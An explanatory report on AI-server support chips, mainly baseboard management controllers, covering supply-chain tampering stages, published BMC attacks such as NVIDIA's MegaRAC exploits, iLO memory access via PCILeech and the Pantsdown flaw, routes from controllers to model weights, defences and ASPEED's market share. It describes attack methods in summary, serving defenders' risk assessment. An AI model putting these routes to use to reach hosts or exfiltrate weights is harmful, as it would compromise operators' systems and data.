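# Support chips in AI servers: who makes the management controllers, PCIe retimers, PCIe switches and voltage regulators, and how far a tampered one could reach

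## The support chips in an AI server and how one could be tampered with

An AI server is a computer that trains or runs machine-learning models. It does its heavy arithmetic on accelerators, processors that do many calculations in parallel, of which NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most familiar. The server's boards also hold dozens of smaller support chips, which manage, connect or power the processors and accelerators but do not run the AI workload.

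Four kinds of support chip matter most for security. A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small always-on computer through which operators monitor, restart and reinstall the server remotely. PCIe retimers and PCIe switches handle traffic on PCIe, the standard high-speed link between processors, accelerators, network cards and storage inside a server. Voltage regulators turn the board's supply voltage into the low voltage that a processor needs. Parts like these get little checking. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) note in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* that buyers seldom verify the origin of microcontrollers, or check whether they have been altered, before building them into larger systems.

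People often claim that support chips are made on older processes, in different plants from accelerators. They also claim that support chips are easier to tamper with than accelerators, and that a tampered one could reach about as much of an operator's fleet. Judging either claim requires knowing something about where the chips sit and who handles them.

### Inside one rack

NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 is a convenient example because NVIDIA documents it in detail and its successor has the same general design. It is a cabinet, or rack, of computers whose 72 GPUs act as one unit. According to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*, the rack has 18 compute trays, flat drawers that each hold two Grace processors and four GPUs. Nine more trays hold switches for NVLink, NVIDIA's link between GPUs. Eight power shelves feed the rack, which uses up to 142 kilowatts, and two Ethernet switches carry management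 traffic.

Every compute tray has a BMC and a Host Management Controller (HMC). NVIDIA's *Hardware*, a guide to the previous GB200 rack, explains that the two chips manage the tray together, and NVIDIA's GB300 release notes (2025) list firmware (the software a chip stores and runs) for both. The HMC's firmware package includes the GPU firmware and the processors' boot firmware. Each compute tray also holds a BlueField-3 card, which handles storage and outside network traffic and has its own BMC. Each NVLink switch tray has a BMC too, so a rack of 72 GPUs has 63 management controllers, counting the HMCs. udn's *AI 機櫃下一個缺的是它？*, a Taiwanese news report, estimates that an NVL72 rack has more than six times as many BMCs as a rack of ordinary eight-GPU servers. A separate management network connects the BMCs to the operators' control systems through the two Ethernet switches.

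PCIe connects the processors, network cards and storage drives within a tray, and a PCIe switch routes traffic between several of these devices. In the GB300, the ConnectX-8 network chip does much of this routing with a built-in PCIe switch. ServeTheHome reported that on NVIDIA's eight-GPU boards of the same generation, this built-in switch does work that used to need other chips. Tampering with that switch in a GB300 tray means tampering with NVIDIA's own network chip.

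A PCIe signal weakens as it crosses a circuit board, and a simple amplifier boosts the noise along with the signal. *Astera Labs IPO* (Patel and Ontiveros, 2024) explains that a retimer instead recovers the data and sends out a clean copy. According to the same source, eight-GPU servers have retimers both on their accelerator boards and in the attached host computers. NVIDIA's component table for the GB300 tray lists no separate retimer, though such a table might well leave out a part that small. In the successor rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, PCIe signals travel about 500 millimetres over circuit board, which *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) attributes to costlier board materials and good transmitting circuits. An operator with both kinds of system may therefore depend heavily on retimers in its eight-GPU servers and hardly at all in its rack-scale systems.

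Power enters the rack as alternating current. The shelves convert it to direct current at about 50 volts and feed it to a copper bar that runs the height of the rack. In a GB300 tray, a distribution board lowers this to 12 volts, and voltage regulators close to the processors lower it again to roughly 1 volt. At that voltage, a GPU using 1,400 watts, the top of the range Chu and colleagues give for this generation, draws about 1,400 amperes. No single small part can carry that much current, so one controller chip directs many power stages that share the load.

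Slow wire links called sideband buses also run between these chips and carry management commands, such as an instruction to change a voltage or a request for a temperature. The common types are I2C, SMBus and PMBus. These buses connect parts that are otherwise unrelated, so a fault in one can affect another. NVIDIA fixed one such fault in the GB300's first release. In rare cases the HMC, a management controller, failed to switch an I2C selector, and a programmable chip on the board could not reach the root of trust, the part that checks other firmware before it runs.

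### From design file to data centre

Most companies that sell chips own no factory. They design the circuit and send the files to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. Astera Labs, which designs retimers, began volume production on a process from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, named after a length in nanometres. A smaller number roughly means smaller and denser transistors. NVIDIA makes its Rubin GPUs on a 3-nanometre process. A mature node is an older one, defined here as 28 nanometres or larger.

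*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, divides a chip's life into stages from concept to disposal. The table keeps the stages relevant to tampering and adds what happens once the chip reaches a board. The last column is inferred from how each stage works.

| Stage | What happens | Who could make a change | How many units one change affects |
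|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers describe the circuit in code and turn it into a layout | A designer, or someone who controls the design software | Every chip of that design |
| Licensed blocks | The designers add ready-made circuits from other companies | An engineer at the block's vendor | Every chip with that block, possibly from several chip companies |
| Masks | Specialists turn the layout into masks, the stencils that pattern the silicon | Someone who intercepts the files, or an employee who can edit them | Every chip from that mask set |
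| Fabrication | The foundry prints the chips on silicon wafers | A process engineer, or the foundry as a whole | From one wafer, with hundreds or thousands of small chips, up to the entire output |
| Packaging and test | Contractors cut up the wafer, enclose each chip and test it | A worker who swaps chips or passes bad ones | The batches on that line |
| Board assembly | A manufacturer solders the chips onto server boards | An assembler who replaces a part, adds one or alters the wiring | The boards from that line, or a chosen few |
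| Firmware loading | The maker installs firmware, and later updates it | A developer at the firmware vendor, or a factory technician | With the vendor, every server that installs the version, including those already running; in the factory, the units at that station |
| Delivery and repair | Carriers, resellers and technicians handle finished servers | Anyone with time alone with the machine | One server or one shipment |

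It is debatable which of these people an operator should worry about most. Rekhi and colleagues used their judgement, not measurements, to rate the danger of a malicious circuit on a relative scale from 0 to 10. A designer, an integrator (who combines the licensed blocks) and a manufacturer working together score 10. The score drops to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. They reason that a designer knows the circuit well enough to pick a trigger that tests will almost never hit, whereas a manufacturer has to fit extra circuitry into a finished layout, where inspectors may spot it. Hicks, a researcher interviewed for Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, also considers tampering easier at the design stage, because designing a chip is so much like writing software.

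*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) weakens one part of this reasoning. Chip layouts consist largely of standard cells, small ready-made logic elements from a library that the foundry supplies. The attacker swaps one cell for another from the same library that looks much the same but does something different, so the layout contains no extra circuitry to find. One person with access to the files could do this while the rest of the plant worked as normal. The gap between designer and foundry employee therefore looks smaller than the NIST scale suggests, at least for an attacker who needs only a small change.

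Testing cannot add a circuit to a chip, but Rekhi and colleagues treat it as a critical stage because a corrupt tester could release altered chips that an honest one would have caught. Thummala and colleagues point out that component suppliers, board makers and integrators each control part of the supply chain, and none of them can see all of it.

### Implants, hardware trojans and malicious firmware

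An implant is any lasting malicious change to a server's hardware or firmware. One type is a hardware trojan, which is a malicious circuit or circuit change that someone builds into a chip during its design or manufacture. Another type is malicious firmware, which doesn't change the silicon. A rogue component that an assembler solders onto a board is also an implant, but not a hardware trojan.

Researchers do not all classify tampering the same way, which explains some apparent disagreements. Rekhi and colleagues hold that a trojan circuit can enter a chip only before packaging. *SenTrojan* (2026), a paper about sensors, also includes trojans inserted after manufacture by replacing components or altering the wiring on the board. Both are right, because *SenTrojan* is also describing changes outside the chip.

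An operator can overwrite malicious firmware with a clean copy if the update mechanism still works as intended. An update can't remove a hardware trojan, so the only sure remedy is to replace the chip.

Many hardware trojans have a trigger, a rare condition that activates them, and a payload, the harm they then do. Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* (2026) describes one that University of Florida researchers built to test their own detection tool. They hid it in a small block of an encryption circuit. When one particular three-byte sequence passed through, the circuit began to leak the secret key, one bit at a time, through a status light. The chance of hitting the trigger by accident was about six in a hundred million per clock cycle, so routine tests would very probably have missed it.

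No one has publicly confirmed a hardware trojan in a shipped server support chip. New Electronics' *Trust no-one* found "little in the way of confirmed instances in commercial hardware" of any kind. The best-known allegation, Bloomberg's 2018 story, was about a tiny chip added to Supermicro server boards rather than a tampered support chip, and government security agencies on both sides of the Atlantic said they had found no evidence for it. The closest claimed case inside a chip is in *ATTRITION* (2022), a paper on defeating trojan detectors. It cites researchers who found a "backdoor" (the paper's quotation marks) in a military-grade chip, but whether anyone planted the feature to do harm remains unproven. The paper's other examples are trojans that researchers made themselves.

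This lack of public reports is less reassuring than it sounds, because the inspections that could reveal a well-hidden circuit take days to weeks per chip and often destroy it, so laboratories inspect only small samples. The case for concern rests on what attackers could do and on evidence from related areas, mostly firmware. NVIDIA's security team found 18 vulnerabilities in a widely used BMC firmware package and wrote nine working exploits, according to its paper *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*. In August 2026 the researcher HD Moore presented 123 confirmed vulnerabilities in management devices from eight vendors, according to Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*. These are programming mistakes that attackers could use to place an implant, but they aren't evidence that anyone has done so.

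### Three questions for each chip

With no confirmed case to learn from, an estimate of the risk has to start from the chips themselves. For each one it helps to ask:

- How easily could someone alter it without anyone noticing?
- What could an altered one do?
- What share of a fleet, meaning all the servers that one operator runs, carries the same part?

How easily tampering can be hidden depends on how many people handle the chip and on what a buyer can compare it with. Buyers of off-the-shelf parts usually have nothing to compare them with, because, as *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) observes, they have neither the design files nor a known-good specimen. The harm an altered chip could do depends on its wiring. A voltage regulator handles none of the server's data but can cut a processor's power, while a retimer carries everything that crosses its link but has no network connection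 of its own. How much of a fleet contains the altered chip depends on purchasing.

How widely a chip is used doesn't determine how much an attacker could do with it. Patel and Ontiveros reported in 2024 that more than 80% of AI servers contained chips from Astera Labs, but that doesn't show what a tampered retimer could do. Market share can also mislead about a particular fleet. Chu and colleagues note that the largest cloud companies usually design their own management modules. Two of these companies may well run different firmware on the same BMC chip. A trojan in the silicon would then reach both, while a change to one company's firmware would affect only that company.

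Tampering can be harder to conceal when it affects a larger share of the fleet. Suppose that a laboratory examines $n$ chips from a batch in which a fraction $f$ is bad, and that it recognises every bad chip it opens, which is a generous assumption. Its chance of finding at least one is $1-(1-f)^n$. With one bad chip in a thousand and a hundred samples, that is about 10%. If every chip is bad, the first sample reveals the tampering. Someone who alters a design therefore reaches the whole production run but exposes the trojan to every inspection of the part, while someone who intercepts a few servers in transit reaches only those servers but runs far less risk of discovery.

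How easily a support chip can be tampered with, how widely it is installed and what harm it could do are separate questions. A power stage might be simple to alter and present in every server an operator owns, yet give an attacker no direct way to read any part of a model. The common claim that support chips are easier targets than accelerators, with a similar reach, combines the first two questions and leaves out the third.

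## What a baseboard management controller can reach

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a complete computer on the server's board, separate from the host. It has its own processor, working memory, flash storage and user accounts. Most BMCs run a version of Linux. HPE's compute tray for the GB200 rack, for example, carries an AST2600, a management chip from the Taiwanese designer ASPEED. The chip runs NVIDIA's edition of OpenBMC, an open-source Linux system for these controllers. NVIDIA also uses OpenBMC for the BMCs on its BlueField cards (NVIDIA, 2025). HPE's ordinary servers use the company's own controller, iLO, and the iLO4 generation runs a commercial operating system instead of Linux.

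The BMC runs on standby power, so it starts when someone plugs the server in, before any host firmware has run. Only cutting the mains supply stops it, according to Moore's *Lights Out* slides. Administrators can therefore repair the server remotely when the host has crashed or is switched off, but security software on the host cannot see what the BMC is doing. Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disks also leaves the BMC's flash untouched, which is how iLOBleed, an implant that came to light on HPE servers in 2021, survived reinstallation.

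However an attacker gets control of a BMC, what they can do next depends on its links to the rest of the server.

### The links, one at a time

Operators reach the BMC through its network port. In a GB200 rack, each compute tray's BMC has its own 1-gigabit port. The management network also reaches the power shelves' controllers, according to NVIDIA's GB200 user guide (2025). Other servers let the BMC share the host's network card. Moore points out that the access rules on that port then apply to both machines, although whoever wrote them probably had only the host in mind. An attacker inside a BMC can also send data out through the port. A 1-gigabit link at full speed moves a terabyte in a little over two hours, so the port's speed alone would not prevent the theft of a large model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

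Software on the host sends commands to the BMC over a slow bus, usually LPC on older servers and eSPI on newer ones. On OpenBMC systems this channel requires no password, so anyone with full administrator (root) rights on the host can create a BMC account or reset an existing account's password. An attack can also go from the BMC to the host. According to Moore, an AST2600 can write to the host's memory over eSPI but cannot read from it this way.

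The BMC imitates USB devices plugged into the host. *iDRACKAR, integrated Dell Remote Access Controller's Kind Approach to the RAM* (Iooss, 2019) reports that the virtual keyboard, mouse and disks of Dell's controller, the iDRAC, appear to the host as ordinary USB devices. A command on the iDRAC also adds a virtual network card. An attacker can use the virtual keyboard to type at the server's console but still faces the login prompt. Restarting the server from a virtual disk avoids the prompt, because the host then runs an operating system that the attacker chose. Moore describes disk volumes that the iDRAC, by design, presents to the host at each start. The host runs their contents before it loads any operating system.

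The host sends its screen image over PCIe to a simple graphics device, usually inside or beside the BMC. The BMC captures the image for remote operators, so it can see anything that appears on the console. More importantly, many PCIe devices can read and write the host's memory without involving its processor, which is called direct memory access (DMA). ASPEED's AST2500 and AST2600 have an engine for this. James (2020), in *Add XDMA Engine Driver*, a discussion among Linux developers, explains that each chip can appear to the host as two PCIe devices and that the BMC can switch off either one.

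The boot flash chip holds the host's start-up firmware and its settings. On many servers the BMC can write to it, so that operators can update the firmware even while the host is off. On those servers, whoever controls the BMC can influence the first code the host runs.

Finally, the BMC has sideband links to other components. It uses PECI on Intel processors and APML on AMD ones to read temperatures and error records and to set power limits. Some vendors' firmware also passes raw commands through to the processor's internal registers. Other sideband links are I2C buses, which reach memory modules, power supplies, riser cards and the power-management chips that set supply voltages. Of the 19 vendors whose commands Moore catalogued, 17 had a command for addressing arbitrary I2C devices.

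Parts on the management bus can also attack the BMC. The BMC requests a description from each part and processes the reply, and Moore found that some BMC firmware doesn't check the lengths and counts in these replies. A counterfeit power supply or a tampered network card could exploit that without a password.

### From the controller into the host

NVIDIA's offensive security team produced the most relevant demonstration for AI data centres. The team found flaws in MegaRAC, firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), while testing NVIDIA's own hardware, according to *Breaking BMC* (2023), DEF CON's summary of the work.

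Several of the 18 flaws helped only an attacker who already had a BMC login. A login was not especially hard to get, because the BMC's response times revealed valid usernames and a weakness public since 2013 let NVIDIA's team obtain a hashed password and guess it offline. The most serious flaw let the team run its own code on the BMC during a login attempt, before the BMC had checked any password. This attack was easier to build because the firmware lacked protections that are standard on modern computers, such as refusing to execute data as code.

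From the BMC, the team used the remote keyboard and screen to change how the host started its operating system, and gained a command line there without any host password. This worked because Secure Boot was off. Secure Boot makes the host's firmware check a digital signature on the operating system's start-up code before running it. The team noted that an attacker could also turn Secure Boot off through the BMC, unless a password protected the host's firmware settings. The host's disk was also unencrypted, so the team could read its contents.

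The other route went through the boot flash chip, which a function in the BMC could read and write directly. The team used that function to change the stored settings and disable Secure Boot. NVIDIA describes this as "tested and confirmed". This method did not depend on the settings menu, so a password on the menu may give less protection than it seems to.

Both routes take effect when the host next starts, and an operator could notice an unplanned restart. Neither involved reading the memory of a running host. AMI has fixed these flaws, but others have since turned up in its firmware, including CVE-2024-54085, which the US government added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025.

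Reading the host's memory directly is harder to notice, and researchers have done it on HPE servers. In *Subverting your server through its BMC*, Périgaud, Gazet and Czarny (2018) analyzed the iLO4 controller in HPE's Gen8 and Gen9 machines and found that its hardware could perform DMA on the host's memory. HPE's software did not offer this feature to users, but modified iLO firmware could use it.

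The same researchers then connected the modified iLO to PCILeech, a tool for attacking a computer through its memory. Synacktiv's *Using your BMC as a DMA device* reports that they inserted their own code into the kernel of a running Linux system in 2 minutes and 38 seconds, without knowing in advance where the kernel was in memory. They had installed the modified firmware through a known flaw in the web server of iLO4 version 2.50, so the attack needed an unpatched controller and a network route to it.

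Copying memory was slow, at about 1 megabyte a second, so reading the 480 gigabytes of usable memory attached to one Grace processor would take five and a half days. An attacker could instead run code in the core of the host's operating system that can read memory at full speed and send data over the host's own network connections.

In a second experiment, described in *Defeating NotPetya from your iLO4*, Czarny, Gazet and colleagues used the iLO to recover a server from NotPetya, destructive malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017. NotPetya encrypted the index of a Windows disk but left the key in memory. The researchers infected a Windows 10 server, read the key through the iLO, and altered the malware in memory so that it decrypted the index. The server started again, although files that NotPetya had encrypted earlier, while Windows was running, stayed encrypted. The experiment shows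 that an iLO4 could both read and change host memory with no working operating system on the host.

The 2019 study of Dell's iDRAC found no way for the BMC to read host memory, although Moore's slides list it as a case of a BMC doing so. Iooss, who worked at ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, had full control of an iDRAC 8 in a PowerEdge R730 server. He searched its USB devices, its video hardware, a programmable logic chip and a hidden PCIe device for a way into host memory. None of them provided one, and trying to reveal the hidden device froze the host.

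An attacker might still be able to perform DMA through a small microcontroller that manages part of the PCIe bus. The iDRAC loads the microcontroller's firmware, and Iooss could send it commands. In his conference slides two months later, he called this "probable" (in French), but he had not done it. The confusion may come from HPE's iLO, since Synacktiv mentions that Iooss had successfully used PCILeech through a flaw in one.

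ASPEED's chips matter more for AI servers, since at least one GB200 tray uses them. In August 2026 Moore still described host memory access from these chips as work in progress. The AST2400 and AST2500 can reach only the first 4 gigabytes of the host's address space. The AST2600 doesn't have this limit, but it is harder to make it act as a device that can start its own transfers. By contrast, Moore called running code on the host through an iLO "trivial" where HPE's management driver is present. A finding about one maker's BMC is therefore weak evidence about another's.

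### Pantsdown

The best-known flaw in ASPEED's chips gives the host control over the BMC, rather than the reverse. Jeffery, Herrenschmidt, Kerr and colleagues (2019) disclosed it in *CVE-2019-6260* and nicknamed it Pantsdown because they felt they had caught much of the industry unprepared.

In the AST2400 and AST2500, an internal bus connects the processor to everything else on the chip. ASPEED built several bridges from that bus to outside interfaces, including LPC, PCIe and a serial port. They were deliberate features, described in ASPEED's programming guide, that let engineers recover a BMC whose firmware had failed or let the host run the BMC's hardware when the BMC had no firmware. Several were open when the chip powered up and required no password. The serial port bridge did require a fixed password, and the host couldn't reach it.

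A root user on the host could use a bridge to read and write all of the BMC's memory, and so could copy the BMC's firmware, replace it with an altered version, or disable the BMC until someone cut the mains power. Many BMCs could not verify their own firmware at start-up, so an operator would have had trouble detecting the change.

The flaw came from the chip, which left its bridges open by default, so it appeared across different host processors and firmware. The researchers observed it on Intel-compatible and IBM POWER servers, and it affected OpenBMC as well as firmware from AMI and Supermicro. Only a change to the silicon could fix it completely, while other fixes had to close the bridges after the fact.

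The bridges were awkward to close. The obvious setting for one LPC bridge blocked writes but still allowed reads. Closing that bridge fully meant turning off a wider feature, which also stopped the host from configuring serial ports and some other functions. One type of BMC restart reopened the bridges until the firmware closed them again. OpenBMC's fix, which Richardson and other Linux developers discussed, closes the bridges early in start-up, but server makers had to opt in. Moore notes that affected parts kept shipping for years after the disclosure.

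Companies that rent out whole physical servers are the most exposed to this. Their customers get root access, so one customer could install an implant in the BMC that stays there for the next customer. An AI company that owns its servers is less exposed, because an attacker must first take over a host. An attacker who succeeded could keep a foothold after the company wiped that host, and would also be on the management network.

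It is less clear whether the AST2600 ships with the bridges enabled. One version of Moore's slides lists it among the chips that do, while another names only the two older chips. In *Add BMC and host driver for PCIe BMC device*, a Linux driver developer says that over the PCIe path the driver uses, the host can reach only the interfaces that the BMC has switched on. That statement and the slides that list the AST2600 may both be right, since the driver covers only one of the possible paths. Operators of AST2600 machines would need to test their own firmware rather than assume that the newer chip is safe.

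Pantsdown gave an attacker much of what a hardware trojan would, though it was not one. The access was built into the silicon of every unit, so a firmware update could block it but not remove it. The flaw lasted for years in a widely used chip even though the manual described it.

### What limits the reach

The main barrier to DMA is the IOMMU (input-output memory management unit), a circuit in the host that checks each memory request from a device against a table and blocks requests for addresses the operating system hasn't granted to that device. In the Linux discussion of ASPEED's DMA engine, Jeffery explained that the host normally tells the BMC which addresses to use and sets up the IOMMU before any transfer.

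An IOMMU only helps when the host has switched it on, and the BMC may be able to interfere with that. Moore's slides list changes to the host's firmware settings that would leave it off after a restart. Moore also warns that a hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one host, may set up the IOMMU's table in a way that exposes those machines' memory to the BMC. Some servers' firmware reserves regions of memory that the IOMMU must leave open for management hardware. Moore still concludes that an IOMMU "can actually matter" on ASPEED systems. With it on, an attacker who wants to read memory quietly has to restart the host first or find a gap in the table.

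How likely a restart is to raise suspicion depends on the operator. NVIDIA's GB200 guide describes software that isolates faults and restarts training jobs automatically, so an extra interruption may go unnoticed.

Secure Boot has a similar weakness. It can stop a host from starting an attacker's operating system, but it doesn't prevent DMA into a running host, and NVIDIA's team showed that a BMC with access to the boot flash may be able to turn it off. The protection is stronger if a separate root of trust checks the flash. NVIDIA's *Appendix B* lists support for Secure Boot and a TPM in the configuration of a GB300 node. A TPM is a security chip that can store keys and record how a machine started. An operator who checks that record before trusting the machine should be able to see a change to Secure Boot.

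Encrypting the disks protects data when an attacker boots the server from another operating system. It would have made the disk in NVIDIA's experiment unreadable, provided the attacker couldn't get the key. Once the server's own operating system is running, however, any key that the host's software uses has to be in memory, where an attacker may be able to read it through DMA. Self-encrypting drives store the key internally, but once unlocked they return readable data to whatever software controls the host.

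Confidential computing addresses the problem more directly. The processor encrypts the memory of a protected virtual machine and blocks access by devices that the machine has not accepted. It can also produce an attestation, a signed report of what is running, which the data's owner can check before releasing decryption keys. If a BMC restarted the host with the feature off, there would be no valid report and the owner would not release the keys. A BMC could still cut the power, and the design must not trust anything the BMC can alter, such as the small chips that tell the host how large its memory modules are. The protection must also cover the GPUs, because they hold the weights during use. None of the iLO and iDRAC experiments ran against a machine with these features.

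### Which controllers in a rack can touch the weights

A rack-scale system has several kinds of controller, and only some of them manage a computer that handles weights. The table shows the controllers in a GB300 rack. The routes in the last column are based on each controller's documented functions and the evidence above, and only the host BMC's have been demonstrated as attacks.

| Controller | Number in the rack | What it manages | Route to model weights |
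|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-tray BMC | 18 | The host's power, start-up, console and firmware | Through the host, by changing how it starts or, on some hardware, by reaching its memory |
| Host Management Controller (HMC) | 18 | The tray's GPUs and their firmware | Only with altered firmware that passes NVIDIA's signature checks |
| BlueField-3 BMC | 18 | The card for storage and outside network traffic | Through the card, if an attacker can change the card's software and the traffic is readable |
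| Switch-tray BMC | 9 | The NVLink switch tray and its own small host | Remote: it would first have to take over the switch's software |
| Power shelf controller | 8 | Power supplies | None |

The compute-tray BMC is the most dangerous because weights pass through the host on their way to the GPUs, and whoever controls the host's operating system also controls the software that loads them. If a model fills the whole rack, one tray's GPUs hold about one eighteenth of it, but the host may have access to much more. It connects to shared storage, and if its credentials let it read the whole model, an attacker needs only one tray. The local drives can also hold weights. In the GB200, each tray has four 3.84-terabyte drives for cached data, and NVIDIA suggests using them for temporary checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model in training.

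The HMC is closer to the GPUs but has a narrower job. NVIDIA signs the HMC's firmware package, which includes the GPU firmware. An attacker who controlled the HMC could probably disrupt the GPUs or falsify readings about them, but could read weights only if the GPU accepted malicious firmware or its existing firmware had a flaw. The HMC communicates with the outside through the tray's BMC, so the BMC is the more likely first target.

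The BlueField card has its own BMC, which does not manage the main host. The card is a small computer with its own processor and operating system. In the GB200, one of its ports connects to the storage network and another to the network used to install and manage the compute trays. An attacker who could use the card's BMC to replace the card's software could read weights as they arrive from storage or interfere with the next software installation on the host. Encrypting data between the storage system and the host would prevent the first attack, but preventing the second would also require the host to verify what it installs.

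In a switch tray, the BMC manages a separate computer that runs the switch's operating system, NVOS. According to NVIDIA's manual for the switch BMC, the two communicate through a network link over USB. The BMC can update several pieces of firmware, including the switch computer's start-up code, after a root of trust has checked them, but only NVOS can begin a firmware update of the NVLink switch chips. Traffic between GPUs crosses those chips and does not pass through the BMC. To redirect or copy that traffic, an attacker who controlled the BMC would have to break into NVOS and then find a way to do it from there. Shutting down the tray would be much simpler and would interrupt the whole rack.

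A power shelf's controller handles no model data. Lenovo's documentation for its GB300 rack lists the controller's functions as power management, monitoring, firmware updates and logs. A GB200 rack needs about 120 kilowatts and has eight power shelves of 33 kilowatts each. Four shelves are enough to run it, so an attacker would have to switch off at least five to leave it short of power.

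## Who designs and makes baseboard management controllers

What an attacker can do through a BMC depends partly on who made it, so operators need to know who made theirs. The supplier is usually ASPEED, a Taiwanese company that owns no factory. It had 125 employees in November 2023, according to Quartr's *ASPEED Technology (5274) Investor presentation summary* (2026).

### How ASPEED came to lead

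Chris Lin, an engineer who had worked on graphics chips, founded ASPEED in November 2004. Lin told the Taipei Times in 2024 that the idea came from Quanta, a Taiwanese server maker that had built the first BMC that year. ASPEED put the same functions on one cheap chip, which gradually replaced bulkier designs. ASPEED says its first chip came in 2005 and its first volume shipment in 2006. Intel's investment arm bought a stake in 2011.

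One competing product line was Pilot, from the Californian company ServerEngines. Emulex, a maker of storage-networking hardware, bought ServerEngines in 2010 (Network Computing, *ServerEngines Acquired By Emulex*, 2010). Avago bought Emulex in 2015 (Fortune, 2016) and later took the name Broadcom. ASPEED bought the Pilot business from Broadcom in 2016 and credits the deal with making it the world's largest supplier of BMC chips. ASPEED's *Server Management* page still lists Pilot 4. The Pilot line had four owners in about six years, so an operator with Pilot chips in older servers would have several companies to ask about the design's history.

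The size of ASPEED's lead depends on what is counted. Taipei Times put its share of the world BMC market at 70% in November 2024, without specifying whether that meant chips or revenue. Morgan Stanley also estimated about 70%, according to udn's *信驊BMC晶片 出貨看增* from May 2026, but only for BMCs in CPU servers (ordinary servers without accelerators). In November 2026, udn cited analysts who put ASPEED's share of the global BMC market at about 80%, again with no stated basis.

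If the two 2026 estimates use the same basis, AI systems must account for at least a third of all BMCs. If they accounted for less, ASPEED could supply every AI system and still not raise a 70% share to 80%. A third is plausible, because in late 2024 Lin expected AI servers to bring in 20% to 25% of ASPEED's revenue in 2025, up from about 15%, and AI orders have kept growing. The analysts may instead have counted differently. None of these estimates gives ASPEED's share of AI servers alone, which is the figure an AI company would most like to know.

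### The other designers

Nuvoton, also Taiwanese, is the main alternative. The memory maker Winbond spun it off in 2008 and still owned 51% of it in early 2024, according to Nuvoton's *2023 Annual Report* (2024). Nuvoton has about 3,660 employees, and its products include battery monitors and voice chips for toys. It ranks itself among the world's top three suppliers of laptop controllers and TPM security chips but makes no such claim for BMCs.

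Dell uses a Nuvoton chip in iDRAC10, its latest management controller. Huang and Wang report in *Nuvoton readies Microsoft co-developed BMC chip for mass production in 2025* that Nuvoton also developed a BMC with Microsoft. Morgan Stanley lists Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alibaba as ASPEED customers, so a single cloud company's fleet may contain both companies' chips. Liu (2026) reports in *Nuvoton expects BMC shipments to expand in 2027 as CSPs, startups join* that Nuvoton expects its BMC business to grow faster in 2027 than in 2026 as new cloud and start-up customers begin mass production.

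Nuvoton's current chip, the NPCM8mnx, passed a security review run by the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs. ELE Times' *Nuvoton's NPCM8mnx BMC Chip Achieves OCP S.A.F.E. Certification* lists the criteria as secure start-up, firmware integrity and secure recovery. These features help keep malicious firmware off the chip, but they would not reveal a circuit that someone added at the factory.

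HPE designs its own chip for iLO, but its GB200 tray uses ASPEED's AST2600, so a company that chose HPE partly to avoid ASPEED would still get ASPEED chips in its AI racks. In China, Huawei's chip division HiSilicon designs BMCs for Huawei's servers. Other Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, use ASPEED, which has also partnered with the Chinese firmware company Byosoft since 2019.

### Why the counts per rack differ

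Published counts of BMCs in newer AI racks range from 71 to 120. In 2024, ASPEED gave figures of 87 for a GB200 NVL72 and 12 for a rack of servers with the older H100 GPU. Its 2025 figures were 71 for a GB300 NVL72 and 15 for an H100 rack (Taipei Times, 2025). In May 2026, udn reported 89 for the GB200 and about 22 for a server with custom accelerators, which cloud companies design for themselves. A DIGITIMES headline that month, listed in *News tagged BMC*, gives Nuvoton's figure as 120 per rack.

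ASPEED doesn't itemize its totals, but they match a count of the controllers in NVIDIA's racks fairly closely. The two generations differ mainly in the number of BlueField cards, each of which has its own BMC. A GB300 compute tray has one card, while each tray in the DGX GB200, NVIDIA's own version of the GB200 rack, has two.

| Controller | GB200 rack, two BlueField cards per tray | GB300 rack |
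|---|---|---|
| Compute-tray BMCs | 18 | 18 |
| Host Management Controllers (HMCs) | 18 | 18 |
| BlueField BMCs | 36 | 18 |
| Switch-tray BMCs | 9 | 9 |
| Power shelf controllers | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 71 |

The GB200 column comes to 81 without its power shelves, which matches the maximum for an NVL72 in a different set of ASPEED slides that Quartr summarised. ASPEED's earlier 87 would fit a rack with six shelves, though that is a guess. The H100 figures would fit four or five servers with three controllers each. These matches suggest, but don't prove, that ASPEED counts HMCs and the cards' controllers as BMCs.

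If so, these controllers may be less separate than they look. A tray's BMC, HMC and BlueField BMC may all use the same ASPEED part, and a hardware trojan in that part would already be in all three.

The figure of 22 is per server, not per rack, and a cloud company's own design need not include NVIDIA's HMCs or BlueField cards. Nuvoton's figure of 120 is probably for a newer rack or counts more types of parts. In November, udn reported that management systems in AI racks now also cover liquid-cooling units and leak detectors. Routes to a model's weights do not increase in proportion to the number of controllers, because only 18 of the 71 controllers in a GB300 rack manage a host that loads the weights.

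### A concentration index, as an illustration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all sellers' market shares in per cent:

$$\mathrm{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of sellers' percentage shares. It is 10,000 for a market with a single seller and close to zero for one with many tiny sellers. If ASPEED had 80% of the BMC market and a single rival had the rest, the index would be $80^2 + 20^2 = 6{,}800$. With a 70/30 split, it would be 5,800. Under the 2023 US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

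The real market has more than two sellers, which lowers the index a little, but the index cannot fall below the square of ASPEED's share, which is 6,400 at 80% and 4,900 at 70%. The index could go under 1,800 only if ASPEED's share dropped below roughly 42%, so the uncertainty about its exact share doesn't change the conclusion.

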